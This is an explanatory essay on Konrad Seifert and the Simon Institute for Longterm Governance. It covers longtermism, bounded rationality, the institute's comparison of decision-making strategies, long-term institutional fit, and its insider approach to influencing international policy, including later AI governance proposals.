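# Konrad Seifert on institutional decision-making and longtermist policy work

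## Konrad Seifert's work and the problem it addresses

Konrad Seifert works on how governments and international organisations handle risks that could do lasting harm to humanity. In March 2021 he and Maxime Stauffer launched the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI), a non-profit in Geneva. He is now its Co-CEO, according to the European Leadership Network's profile *Konrad Seifert*, and Stauffer has the same title on Manifund, a charitable funding site. Seifert's work there covers the international governance of fast-changing technology and how the design of institutions and policies accounts for future generations. He has co-written almost all his published work on policymaking, mostly with Stauffer, so it is rarely clear which of them first had an idea.

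### Longtermism, catastrophic risk and better decisions

Seifert came to policy through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. They argue that future people's lives matter too and that, if civilisation lasts, most of the people who will ever live are still to come. The argument also assumes that people alive today can predictably help those future people, which critics dispute.

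Preventing catastrophes is the usual candidate. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The difference is that humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a horrible global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild.

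Many of these dangers are tail risks, unlikely outcomes that would cause extreme harm, and politicians have little incentive to address them. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year. A minister who serves for four years has about a 0.4% chance of seeing it happen in office, but over a century the chance is nearly 10%. Each minister can reasonably expect to get away with ignoring the problem, although together they run a considerable risk. According to Riley Harris's *Summary: Longtermist institutional reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill set out to explain why political institutions tend to consider only the current generation, or even just the current election cycle, when making decisions. John and MacAskill want to change the institutions, for example by adding research institutes inside government and an assembly for the future.

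Others in effective altruism focus on what they call improving institutional decision-making, which means helping governments and other powerful bodies make better high-stakes decisions. In *Improving decision making in key institutions*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that a few institutions play an outsized role in managing the largest risks, so even a small improvement in how they reason could matter a great deal. There also seems to be room for improvement, since political experts sometimes do worse than simple actuarial predictions when they estimate the chances of events up to five years ahead.

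But 80,000 Hours recommends the cause with unusual hesitation. The people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to work on. The options range from forecasting and prediction markets to company governance and voting reform, and it is unclear how readily important institutions would adopt any of them. 80,000 Hours guesses that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of work it likes best, depending on how one counts. The case for the cause as a whole is stronger than the case for any particular way of pursuing it. Seifert and Stauffer chose to work on how people in policymaking take in and use information, starting from the work of Herbert Simon.

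### Herbert Simon and bounded rationality

Simon (1916–2001) worked across political science, psychology, computer science and economics, and won both the Turing Award (1975) and the Nobel Prize in economics (1978). His best-known idea is bounded rationality. In the textbook account of rational choice, a person lists every option, works out what would follow from each and how likely it is, and takes the best. Simon pointed out that people can do this only for very simple problems. In other cases there are too many options, the consequences are partly unknown, and people run out of time and attention. So they use shortcuts. They might consider the options one by one and stop at the first that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Given these limits, that can be a sensible way to decide.

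Giving policymakers more information may not improve their decisions. A diplomat with twenty reports on her desk and a vote on Thursday doesn't have time to read and weigh them all, so a twenty-first report, however accurate, may not help. Someone who wants to help her would do better to work on how she selects and interprets information.

In a footnote to *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) explained that they chose the name because Simon's research represents much of the knowledge that SI builds on and hopes to add to. They had more than bounded rationality in mind. In a later research paper with four co-authors, *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues, 2022), they credit Simon with pioneering work on the structure of complex systems and on computational methods. They complain that scholars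 of policymaking have mostly moved away from his approach, some to purely qualitative studies and others to models of perfectly rational actors that are too simple.

Simon's idea of bounded rationality doesn't itself favour future generations, although Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages charitable giving, describes SI as building on his "vision of future-oriented policymaking". A government could process information very well and use all of it to win the next election. Seifert and Stauffer's concern for the future came from the movement in which they had been working since their student days.

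### EA Geneva and the 2018 plan

The two met in 2014 while studying international relations and founded Effective Altruism Geneva (EA Geneva) the following year. Seifert broke off his studies in 2016 to professionalise the organisation and its projects. The European Leadership Network profile also credits him with co-founding Effective Altruism Switzerland and building it into an organisation with an annual budget of about half a million Swiss francs. He remains on its board.

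Seifert's first long text on existential risk ("x-risk") dates from January 2018, when he was executive director of EA Geneva. In *Strategic support for the x-risk mitigation ecosystem*, Florent Berthet, Oliver Bramford and Seifert (2018) observed that more and more organisations were working on existential risk, but nobody had an up-to-date overview of the risks or of who was working on what. Organisations also had trouble finding qualified people and turning their research into action, and funding lagged behind the scale of the problem.

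Their plan had six steps:

1. Interview people in the field to find out what they needed.
2. Draw the most accurate picture possible of the risks and of the people working on them.
3. Compare that picture with a list of possible projects, and look for gaps.
4. Fill the gaps, or find an existing organisation in a better position to do so.
5. Bring more talented people into the field.
6. Make the people already in it more effective.

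For the second step, they imagined an online tool in which anyone could enter probability estimates, see how these changed the overall picture, and find where other users disagreed. They modelled the third on Charity Science Health, which had looked for work that others were not doing and chose to send text messages reminding Indian families to vaccinate their children. The last two steps included fundraising among Swiss foundations, career guidance, and a building where people working on existential risk could live and work together.

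The plan was very broad. The ideas under step four alone ranged from political advocacy for safety rules to software that would scan AI source code for dangerous goals, and Berthet and colleagues thought that developing such products could eventually take hundreds of people. They set no budget or deadline. They wrote that they were confident their team had everything it needed to overcome any obstacle, but it had only three people, one of them a volunteer who also worked as a marketing consultant.

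Still, two ideas from the white paper lasted: that research on existential risk seldom led to action, and that Geneva, with its 99 international organisations and 173 state representations, was a good place to address this. Work on both had already begun at EA Geneva, where Bramford was co-leading a research project on policymaking and Stauffer was using complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, to help organisations get beyond the research phase.

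### A book that became a set of papers

From about 2018, Stauffer and Seifert led a working group at EA Geneva on understanding and improving policymaking, which led to a plan for a book. When Stauffer presented part of the research in his 2020 talk *How to guard the guardians themselves*, they had been working on it for about 18 months. The book was to be 50,000 words long, and he hoped to have a full manuscript by the end of that summer.

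Maxime Stauffer and Seifert (2020) posted *Call for feedback and input on longterm policy book proposal* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, in July 2020. They presented the proposed book, *Longterm Political Decision-making*, as a practical guide to making future generations a central concern of policy. They meant it for people who make or try to influence policy, and for scholars who study how policy comes about. They drew on literature reviews and more than 30 interviews with senior practitioners and researchers.

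The first of the five chapters explains longtermism and the moral case for it, and examines why political institutions neglect future generations despite mattering so much to them. Chapter two treats policymaking as a system of actors, networks and rules, and identifies four ways to influence it: through the supply of information, the way people process it, the structure of networks, and the rules of the system. Chapter three uses research on lobbying and advocacy to give advice on engaging with policymakers, and favours working with them from the inside. Chapter four compares four ways of helping officials decide, including simulation exercises and formal scoring of options. Chapter five sets out a research agenda that leans strongly towards computer models of policymaking.

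The replies were friendly but fairly critical. weeatquince, a reader who promoted long-term policymaking in the UK Parliament, rated the book's value to policymakers as medium-low. The chapters on how policy works seemed accurate but basic to someone who worked in policy, and the research agenda seemed too theoretical for anyone who wanted to develop policy within the next few years. Khorton, who also worked in policy, said she would have been disappointed to buy a book on longtermist policy and find that it explained what she already did in her job. Others did not see why the book combined general chapters with longtermist ones.

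These readers were judging an outline, and weeatquince added that a good survey of the academic work on how policy gets made could be really useful. But the objection is serious for Seifert and Stauffer because it concerns the audience they most wanted. An outsider can offer officials either a skill they lack or knowledge of a subject they don't follow. An account of the policy process provides neither, because officials already know how their institutions work.

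When they launched SI on 29 March 2021, Stauffer and Seifert announced that they would publish working papers before any book, to make their past work more useful and improve it faster. They did not mention the criticism, but the change addressed part of it, since separate papers can go to separate readers. The five foundational papers on their list follow the five chapters almost one for one, from "Policymaking for the long-term future" to an agenda for research and practice. By then they had also conducted more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers. Through SI, they could offer training and build networks as well as write.

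Journals rejected two of the three papers and accepted one, according to the Simon Institute's year-one review of April 2022. *Futures* rejected the first, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, which introduces long-term institutional fit, meaning how well an institution matches long-term problems in space, time, function and representation. *Government Information Quarterly* rejected the paper that grew out of chapter four. *Complexity* accepted the paper on computer models after major revisions. That paper was the most technical of the three, and the Simon Institute said it was not meant to be directly useful for policymakers.

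### What Seifert wrote, and with whom

That paper has six authors, with Stauffer first and Seifert third. Political scientists have found that policy in many countries and organisations mostly changes in small steps and now and then makes a large jump, so a few changes account for most of the money that governments move around. The paper is about what produces the jumps. Stauffer and colleagues sorted 41 earlier works by their use of complexity theory and found that 26 contained no formal model. They then built one, a simulation in which simple actors influence one another through a network that changes along with them. An actor's influence in the simulation depended on its surroundings and on outside events that made dialogue and agreement easier. The authors call it a baseline model, and it is better read as a demonstration of method than as evidence about any real negotiation.

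Two long Forum posts present Seifert's views on policy in plainer form. He and Stauffer both signed the 2021 launch post, which was published from Stauffer's account. The 2022 year-one review is on Seifert's own Forum profile, konrad, but it uses "we" throughout to mean the institute. None of the other posts there under his name alone explains his approach to policymaking.

Seifert's own views are clearest in the comments under the launch post, where he answered most of the questions himself, some at length, and was more tentative than in the post. When one reader asked what would happen if SI's board decided that the institute had failed, he replied that the board had full power to close it. He quoted one of its members, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who saw the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases", and added that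 for the moment they were unsure themselves. In a longer exchange he explained why he preferred working with officials to campaigning in public. Even in these replies he mostly writes "we", so they reflect SI's thinking as much as his own.

His part in other texts was smaller. He helped research the 2020 talk, which Stauffer presented. Five members of Effective Altruism Norway thanked him, among others, for feedback on their article about longtermist policymaking. More recently, he and four other members of NEVER, a group within the European Leadership Network, wrote a commentary on how to govern emerging technology, in which they compare the dangers of nuclear weapons with those of new biotechnologies. SI has moved in a similar direction, narrowing its work from global catastrophic risks in general to the governance of AI, according to the EA Forum's page *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

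## Helping policymakers use information under uncertainty

Before SI turned towards AI, Seifert and Stauffer had based it on the claim that people in policymaking already receive more information than they can use. In their launch post, they contrasted SI with research centres such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which supply information about catastrophic risks. SI would help officials and diplomats use that information.

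### Too much to read and too little time

They made the case most plainly in the Simon Institute's *A Very Short Guide to Decision-making on Wicked Problems* (2021). The institute published it with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects researchers with the UN and where Stauffer also worked. Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers published more than 100,000 academic articles on the disease during 2020. An official who read ten a day would have needed 27 years to finish them, but governments had to decide about lockdowns within weeks.

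Nobody yet knows some of the things an official in that position most needs to know, such as how far closing schools would slow the disease. She also has far more material than she can read. New research may eventually answer some of her questions, but it also adds to her reading. Stauffer and Seifert conclude that she will always have to decide under some uncertainty, and they would rather improve how she processes information than send her more of it.

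The guide is only a few pages long because, they write, people get better at making decisions through practice, not reading. It contains a handful of techniques. Readers should look for the few solutions that are much better than average, and for worst cases, even unlikely ones. They should watch for scope insensitivity, the tendency to give problems attention out of proportion to their size. Before settling on a decision, they should imagine that it has failed completely. If the failure doesn't surprise them, they probably know what to fix, and they should repeat the exercise until it does.

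Research on decisions in general supports this diagnosis up to a point. In Lab Manager's *Want to Make Better Decisions?*, the Stevens Institute of Technology reported that most people decide worse when they get additional facts and details. That research was not about policymakers, who know their subjects and often have staff to sort through the papers. Still, people who run public agencies seem to recognise the problem. A handbook for leaders of American transport agencies, the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), has a part on managing information, which combines lessons from experienced leaders with findings from cognitive science.

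But an official may have 100,000 papers on a disease and no good study of the measure she is about to approve. For its *ESRC Global Evidence Report* (2024), the Behavioural Insights Team surveyed and interviewed senior policymakers and looked for gaps in the evidence available to governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It examined individual studies, reviews of studies and the adoption of evidence. If there are gaps in all three, helping officials process the evidence they have addresses only part of the problem.

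The objection is stronger for the risks that Seifert and Stauffer care about most. Researchers can study many ordinary epidemics, but no engineered pandemic has killed a large part of humanity. Although diplomats receive too much information overall, little is known about existential risk. The Simon Institute itself wrote in 2022 that longtermist organisations agreed that robust policy ideas were lacking, especially at the international level, and processing information better can't make up for that lack.

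### A comparison of four strategies

Stauffer and Seifert found plenty of research on how to supply policymakers with better evidence and predictions, but no review that compared ways of helping groups in politics process information. So they did one themselves, and Stauffer presented the preliminary results in his 2020 talk.

They treated policymaking as a social network and concentrated on policy teams, the small groups inside it that have to make sense of a problem and design a response. From the literature and about 30 interviews with technical officers, diplomats and policymakers, they drew up a list of 12 strategies, which they narrowed down to four:

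- Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a formal procedure in which a team scores its options on several criteria, weights the criteria and compares the totals.
- Serious games are simulations, such as tabletop exercises, in which decision-makers experience the results of their choices.
- Nudging means making small changes to the way a choice appears, for example by changing which option people get if they do nothing.
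- Team diversity means mixing people of different backgrounds, ethnicity or seniority.

They found 194 references and reviewed 111 of them, spread roughly evenly across the four strategies. They then rated each strategy's likely impact and, separately, the strength of the evidence for it.

The impact rating had 14 variables in two parts. The first part covered effects, measured by whether a strategy contributed to things that help groups decide well, such as good facilitation, group cohesion, wide participation and a clear process. The second covered how well the strategy suited the conditions of politics, which include time pressure, uncertainty about facts and values, and slow feedback on whether a policy worked. Every score was a yes or a no because the literature was not precise enough for a finer scale.

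MCDA and serious games did much better than nudging and diversity on impact. On evidence strength all four came out as "medium", but for different reasons, as Stauffer explained:

| Strategy | Quality of the studies | Consistency of the results | Relevance to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCDA | Fairly low | Fairly good | Good |
| Serious games | Weak | Acceptable | High |
| Nudging | High | Poor | None of the studies dealt with political decisions |
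| Team diversity | Low | Very low | Mostly companies and other organisations |

Good experiments support nudging, but they concern simple choices about passwords, food and energy use. Researchers who study diversity struggle to agree on what it is, and most of the benefits they report are for innovation. The literature on MCDA and serious games, by contrast, is about public decisions.

### How much the ranking can support

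The scoring favoured the two winners, MCDA and serious games, for reasons that have little to do with whether they improve decisions. MCDA is a structured group procedure, usually with a facilitator, so it gets credit for facilitation, participation and clear process almost by definition, as does a serious game. A nudge changes how one person makes one choice, so it could hardly score on group cohesion however well it worked. The scoring also counted politics twice, in the ratings for fit and for evidence. This lowered the scores of nudging and diversity, but a lack of studies in parliaments and ministries doesn't show that a strategy would fail there. Because the scores were yes-or-no, a strategy that helps slightly gets the same mark as one that helps enormously.

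Stauffer acknowledged most of the review's weaknesses. He described the references behind it as mostly of "low to mediocre quality". The review covered only four of a vast number of strategies, and treated them as separate even though a team could use MCDA inside a serious game. He and Seifert could say that MCDA tends to produce an orderly and inclusive discussion, but not whether the resulting decisions left more people better off.

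That last gap is partly excusable. The Effective Institutions Project, a group that grew out of effective altruism's work on the subject, argues for judging decisions by their process rather than their outcome, because outcomes depend so much on luck. For example, a minister who prepares sensibly for a flood that never comes has not made a bad decision. But judging by process requires some reason to think that the process leads to better results on average, and for most of these strategies the research doesn't provide one.

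Stauffer also said that the four strategies were only loosely related to information processing, since none of them directly changes how people perceive and use information. This limit is more awkward for SI's whole approach, because he and Seifert had started from the idea that policymakers struggle to process the information they receive, but ended up recommending ways to run a meeting. Those may be good ways to run a meeting, but their success would not show that the original idea was right, and that idea gives little reason to choose them.

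This work became the paper that *Government Information Quarterly* rejected. The Simon Institute didn't give the journal's reasons, so the rejection is weak evidence of any particular flaw, but it does mean the ranking is still preliminary.

*Less than 5% of papers on the use of research*, by Campbell and Moore, found the same shortage of good studies in the literature on how health policymakers use research. Very little of that literature tested whether any intervention worked. The few tests supported tailoring the presentation of findings to the policymaker and discussing them in seminars or roundtables. These methods fall between supplying information and improving how people process it. Stauffer and Seifert contrast those two approaches sharply and leave little room for anything in between.

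More recent work has used the two favoured methods but has done little to settle whether they help. Huang, Metzger and colleagues, in *Analyzing Swiss Energy Policy Through a Fuzzy BWM-PROMETHEE Approach*, applied a form of MCDA to Swiss energy policy to include social and political criteria that other analyses often neglect. This shows that analysts can use the method on a real and contested subject, but not that it improved Swiss officials' decisions. Béchard, Hodgetts and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking through the 'wall of complexity' in a politically themed microworld*, studied how prior knowledge affects decisions in a simulated political setting. Their 53 participants included 12 members of Quebec's National Assembly and 8 city councillors, according to Cursus' *The wall of complexity* (2025). Getting 20 working politicians to take part is an achievement, given how much trouble SI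 later had running its own pandemic exercise. But the study compared politicians with ordinary citizens and did not test whether a simulation makes politicians better at their jobs.

To run such a test, one could take 40 policy teams facing similar budget decisions, train half of them in MCDA, and a year later have judges rate the decisions without knowing which teams were trained. This would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't cover rare catastrophes, but we would learn more from it than from further papers that describe the method.

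Even an effective tool helps only if policymakers use it. Stauffer thought that officials and technical staff could learn a quick version of MCDA, but he doubted that it would suit politicians, whose difficulty is often that they interpret the same problem differently. The Effective Institutions Project recommends checking any reform against a model of behaviour change in which people need capability, opportunity and motivation to act differently. SI's training courses, one of which was on MCDA for groups, mainly provide capability. An official who learns the method may still have no time to use it, and may have a boss who has already decided.

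### What MCDA does with a disagreement

The best argument for MCDA may not depend on those studies. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, recommends it when the criteria are hard to compare and people with different perspectives have a stake in the decision. Those perspectives enter through the weights, which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research explains reflect the decision-makers' preferences. The weighted sum then ranks the options.

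Here is an invented example. A health ministry can afford either a seasonal vaccination programme or a system of pathogen surveillance, which looks for dangerous new diseases. The team scores both from 0 to 10 on three criteria and tries two sets of weights:

| Criterion | Vaccination | Surveillance | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present benefit | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe reduction | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
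| Feasibility | 8 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With weights A, vaccination gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.8 and surveillance gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.9, so the ministry should vaccinate. With weights B and the same factual judgments, vaccination drops to 5.0 and surveillance rises to 6.8, so the ministry should build the surveillance system.

The team can also find the weight on catastrophe reduction at which the ranking changes. If that weight is *w* and feasibility keeps its weight of 0.3, present benefit has a weight of 0.7 − *w*. Vaccination then scores 8 − 6*w* and surveillance scores 5.3 + 3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.3, at 6.2 points each, and surveillance scores higher when *w* is above 0.3.

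This helps two colleagues who had been arguing about vaccines see that they disagree about whether catastrophe reduction deserves more than 0.3 of the total weight, and that they can stop arguing about feasibility. But the method can't determine what the weight should be. Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn, of ETH Zurich, compares MCDA with cost-benefit analysis and with indicator systems that don't add the separate results together, as ways of justifying policy when people hold several values. One of her concerns is whether an evaluation makes the conditions behind its results transparent. MCDA can do this if the ministry publishes the table, but if it announces only that surveillance won by 6.8 to 5.0, readers can't see the weights, which are the most important choice.

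A scale from 0 to 10 is also a problem for anyone who cares about tail risks, because it tends to flatten large differences between options. Stauffer and Seifert say in their guide that a few solutions can be massively more effective than most others. If surveillance had a real chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill a hundred million people, scoring it 8, the same as vaccination's score for present benefit, might badly understate its value. A careful team can correct for this by setting weights that reflect the size of the stakes, but a hurried team will probably choose numbers that feel reasonable and so reintroduce scope insensitivity.

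### Better tools for bad aims

Users choose the criteria in MCDA, so they can use it to pursue any aim. A ministry that mainly wants to protect its budget can make that a criterion, weight it heavily and find the policy that best protects the budget. A serious game about a pandemic might teach one delegation how to prevent an outbreak and another how vulnerable its rivals are.

People in effective altruism therefore distinguish between value-neutral and value-oriented work on institutions. Value-neutral work helps an institution pursue its existing aims more competently. Value-oriented work tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. A simple model shows why this matters by multiplying the value of an institution's aims by its skill in pursuing them. If the aims are worth +3 and the skill is 2, the institution does 6 units of good, and doubling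 its skill raises that to 12. If the aims are worth −3, doubling its skill raises the harm from 6 units to 12. The Effective Institutions Project similarly warns that work that takes an institution's goals as given can benefit the institution and harm everyone else.

Defenders of value-neutral work can reply that most institutions exist to benefit someone, so making all of them more competent should help on balance. They can also argue that well-meaning organisations may be the first to hear of new tools, which spread through professional networks. Both points are plausible but not very reassuring, because a few harmful institutions could outweigh many mildly useful ones, and plenty of organisations are both ruthless and quick to adopt new methods.

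SI's work was never purely value-neutral. Stauffer and Seifert wanted decisions to be "more anchored in ethics" as well as better reasoned, and they chose whom to train and on what. A workshop on pandemic preparedness for people involved with a disarmament treaty is much safer than a general course in decision-making for anyone who will pay. But UN bodies are made up of states, so a delegate who has learned to weigh options clearly still defends her government's position, whatever it is, and may defend it better.

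### Long-term institutional fit

Stauffer and Seifert's other main idea, long-term institutional fit, more directly concerns the purpose of institutions. According to the summary of *Policymaking for the Long-term Future* on Seifert's website, institutions must improve on its four dimensions (space, time, function and representation) to contribute to the resilience and advancement of civilisation. Researchers in environmental governance were already familiar with the idea of fit. They might ask, for example, whether a fishing authority's borders match the range of the fish.

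Spatial mismatches are the easiest to see. A new virus can reach every continent within weeks, but each country decides for itself how much to spend on detecting outbreaks. A country pays the full cost of its own surveillance while much of the benefit goes to others, so it will tend to spend too little.

A temporal mismatch can occur because political cycles are too short for a problem or too long. A government with a four-year term may have to decide where to bury nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, hold a full review only about every five years, and biotechnology can change a lot between reviews. Good long-term policy seems rare even where the problem is well known. Sprinz (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, suggests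 that protecting the ozone layer may be a success among global environmental policies, but calls it only a partial exception.

The same convention can illustrate a functional mismatch, in which an institution lacks the powers or expertise its task requires. The states that drew it up banned biological weapons but created no inspectorate to check whether anyone was making them.

People born in 2150 will live with the results of today's decisions, but they have no vote and no ambassador to represent them. John and MacAskill propose an assembly for the future as one possible remedy, and an ombudsman for future generations is another. Stauffer said in 2020 that there were more than 60 such mechanisms and that nobody knew which were most effective.

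Of the four dimensions, only representation addresses the objection about bad aims. An institution with worldwide reach, a long planning horizon and strong powers would fit long-term problems very well on the other three, but if its leaders had bad aims, it would be far more dangerous than today's weak institutions. Representation helps because it gives an institution some reason to care about people it would otherwise ignore. But somebody alive today has to speak for those people and guess what they would want. An ombudsman for future generations would presumably ask the health ministry to put more than 0.3 on catastrophe reduction, and a patients' group would ask for less. The four dimensions give reasons to include both in the decision, but they don't settle how much each should count.

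After *Futures* rejected the paper, the Simon Institute began to rework it, and by April 2022 the institute was discussing the practical implications of the four dimensions with the Swiss government. These discussions are a sign of interest, but they are far from evidence that an institution became better suited to long-term problems.

At the launch, Stauffer and Seifert listed institutional reform as one of four improvements that long-term governance needs, along with changes to society's narratives, policy agendas and decision-making. They chose to start with decision-making to build the capacity for the other three. Seifert explained in the comments that advice on process was a "great middle way" until SI had more experience and standing, because it gave them something tangible to offer, avoided conflicts of interest and kept their options open. The tools were thus partly a way to become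 useful to people whose priorities SI hoped to change later.

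## Gaining influence inside international institutions

At the start of their launch post, Stauffer and Seifert set out SI's theory of change, the chain of steps by which they expected a small non-profit to affect the long-term future:

1. SI aims to help civilisation flourish over the long term.
2. For that, humanity has to anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build resilient systems.
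3. Policymaking, in national governments and international organisations, is the strongest tool for doing so.
4. It needs at least four improvements: narratives that include future generations, institutions that take their interests into account, agendas that cover tail risks, and better decision-making.
5. SI starts with decision-making, to build the capacity for the other three.

They adopted the longtermist view that catastrophic risks are important without arguing for it, which is fair enough given their readers. It is less obvious that these risks should come before everything else that affects how well the future goes. A year later, the Simon Institute acknowledged that long-term governance could also address other problems, such as sustaining progress, and said only that existential risk seemed the most urgent.

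They also gave no argument for their bolder claim, that policymaking is "the most influential form of explicit value-driven coordination". Markets coordinate billions of people but don't fit that description, because nobody steers them towards a shared value. Companies can fit it, though. According to the Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a 2023 submission to the UN, a handful of large corporations have made the main advances in AI for at least a decade, and any single nation finds them difficult to regulate. That could be a reason for governments to work together, or a reason to work with the companies.

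Stauffer and Seifert mostly cited other people's research, such as Tyler John's on institutions, for the four improvements. The last step is their own, and the word "capacity" in it is ambiguous. It could mean that officials who reason better about tail risks might go on to reform their own institutions, or that SI might gain contacts, knowledge and a reputation by helping them, and use these to press for reforms later. Stauffer and Seifert argued mainly that SI would gain capacity. In their view, consensus in policymaking emerges gradually through interaction, so anyone who wants to shape it has to stay involved for a long time. They said little about why officials with better methods would start to care more about future generations.

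### Working quietly in Geneva

If influence comes from knowing people for a long time, it makes sense to live where the diplomats are. In their workshop slides, *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann counted 3,236 meetings and 207,147 delegates a year in Geneva. Someone who gets to know the diplomats posted there can reach many governments without leaving the city. Foundations in Geneva also hold about $17 billion, which is almost impossible for organisations based elsewhere to access. The founders had already lived in the city since 2014.

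The money and the existing contacts explain why Geneva suited Seifert and Stauffer, but they don't show that Geneva is the best place to influence the UN, whose Secretary-General and General Assembly sit in New York. The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022), on its work with a UN reform agenda, lists four contacts for particular proposals, of whom two worked in Geneva and two in New York.

Within Geneva, SI planned to deal with small groups of people through personal contacts. Stauffer and Seifert feared that publicity would backfire. Public attention can shift a political agenda, they wrote, but it can easily do harm if the organisation can't handle the response. Seifert gave SI's launch as an example. Announcing it on the Forum brought good questions that two people could answer. A big newspaper announcement to all of international Geneva would probably have brought more reactions than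 they could handle, and might have damaged SI's reputation before it was established.

SI's quiet approach also suited some officials. According to Stauffer and Seifert, "inside activists" in international organisations welcomed SI because an outsider can start discussions that they can't start without risking trouble at work. SI ran its training with established bodies, such as the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, and left out the effective altruism brand to avoid reputational damage. But the founders kept "longterm" in the institute's name, partly to remind themselves of their values when choosing projects.

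### The rule against recommendations

The Simon Institute's strictest rule was to make no policy recommendations of its own. The institute would help officials with their decision-making process and leave others to propose treaties and regulations. In 2022 it restated the rule and added that it would offer policy ideas only jointly with experts on the subject.

One reason was the harm that a bad recommendation can do, since governments may be stuck with it for decades and it can discredit everyone associated with it. Another was that there were few good recommendations to make. Stauffer and colleagues sorted knowledge about global catastrophic risks into types and rated how far research had got with each. They rated progress on concepts, such as the idea that a catastrophe can be a cascade of events, as medium. Progress on prescriptions, such as which measure would cut a risk from 10% to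 5%, was "very low", so an organisation that recommends specific treaties is mostly guessing.

An official newly persuaded that engineered pandemics deserve attention will want to know what to do about them. SI relied on researchers elsewhere for an answer, and if they had none, it had no advice to pass on through the network it had built. Process is also hard to separate from substance, because anyone who chooses a workshop's topic is already recommending that people think about it.

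The rule didn't last. In 2021 Stauffer and Seifert had ruled out recommendations only for "the foreseeable future", and by July 2022 the Simon Institute planned to contribute to the design of several UN proposals. In its 2023 submission, the Simon Institute made four recommendations about AI:

- scholarships at leading AI centres for experts from poorer countries, along with forecasting experts for the UN
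- a multilateral forum to coordinate independent audits of advanced AI systems
- international sharing of reports on AI incidents
- safety standards that work together across countries without being identical

SI consulted its partners on the submission and held three workshops beforehand, so the submission was just about consistent with the rule, but SI sent it to the UN under its own name alone. Schmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, praised a seven-page response that SI wrote to the draft of the same agreement. SI's profile on the donation site Every.org now lists developing policy recommendations among its main activities. The founders had justified the rule by SI's inexperience and the shortage of good ideas, so dropping it was reasonable once they thought that either had changed.

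### Aird's questions about campaigning

These rules reflect a preference for insider strategies (working directly with policymakers) over outsider strategies (campaigning publicly to pressure them). Michael Aird, who had read the launch post in draft, raised doubts about this with Seifert in the comments, although he leaned towards Seifert's side from the beginning.

Stauffer and Seifert had presented the choice as one between campaigning in public and building up an organisation. Aird pointed out that one can also make specific recommendations privately to the few people who decide, which might work especially well for cheap, technical measures that hardly anyone else is paying attention to. Seifert replied that he counted such targeted advocacy as part of building capacity, because it shows an organisation who its allies are and lets it test ideas on a small scale. SI's own advocacy would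 stay general for now, for example by saying that the world grossly neglects catastrophic threats. On specific proposals, Seifert said that longtermists didn't yet have fully worked-out designs to lobby for.

Aird also wondered whether the problems might be too urgent for such a patient approach, although he didn't think so himself. A catastrophe could come soon, or governments could set the broad direction of some policy area within a few years. Seifert sympathised, but he thought a new actor could not sustainably act with urgency, because established ones first want to see whether it will last. If SI sounded too alarmed, it would lose the little credibility it had. He would rush to use a big opening, such as the changes in government budgets during a pandemic, only if SI already had a finished proposal or was working directly with the policymakers. He expected most of SI's potential impact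 to come 5 to 20 years later, between 2026 and 2041. One possible milestone was the reassessment of the UN's 2030 Agenda, which contains its development goals.

A 20-year plan begun today could easily be too late. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, starts from the possibility that a catastrophe is only a few years away and concludes that extra effort does more good in advocacy and engagement than in research. SI, however, had five years to make contacts before the UN brought its member states to Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses alongside that summer's G7 summit. Seifert's argument supports starting early but offers little help to anyone who did not.

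Seifert and Aird disagreed most about windows of opportunity, periods when a normally impossible change becomes possible. Stauffer and Seifert held that such windows are rare and that only established networks can use them, citing Lundgren and colleagues (2017) and Aviram and colleagues (2019). Seifert thought that insiders could sometimes even create them. Aird asked whether outsiders could create them too. He guessed that public campaigns had opened windows for action on climate change, and had the impression that marches and protests had done so for civil rights.

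Seifert replied that public advocacy creates "windows of implementation" instead. When pressure mounts, policymakers want to show that they are trying, so they do whatever looks best. A campaign therefore helps only if somebody has already worked out a good proposal. Campaigns are also hard to redirect when their organisers change their minds.

This is a useful warning for catastrophic risks, where a hasty response could make things worse. Public alarm about engineered pandemics might lead a government to improve its disease surveillance, but it might also lead it to fund secret research on the pathogens people fear. The warning is less convincing as a general account of what campaigns do. If Aird was right about civil rights, the protesters made politicians deal with a problem that many had been content to leave alone, rather than only speeding up laws that officials had already drafted.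 Seifert conceded some of this when he wrote that someone with only one shot might as well try public advocacy and hope that it goes vaguely in the right direction.

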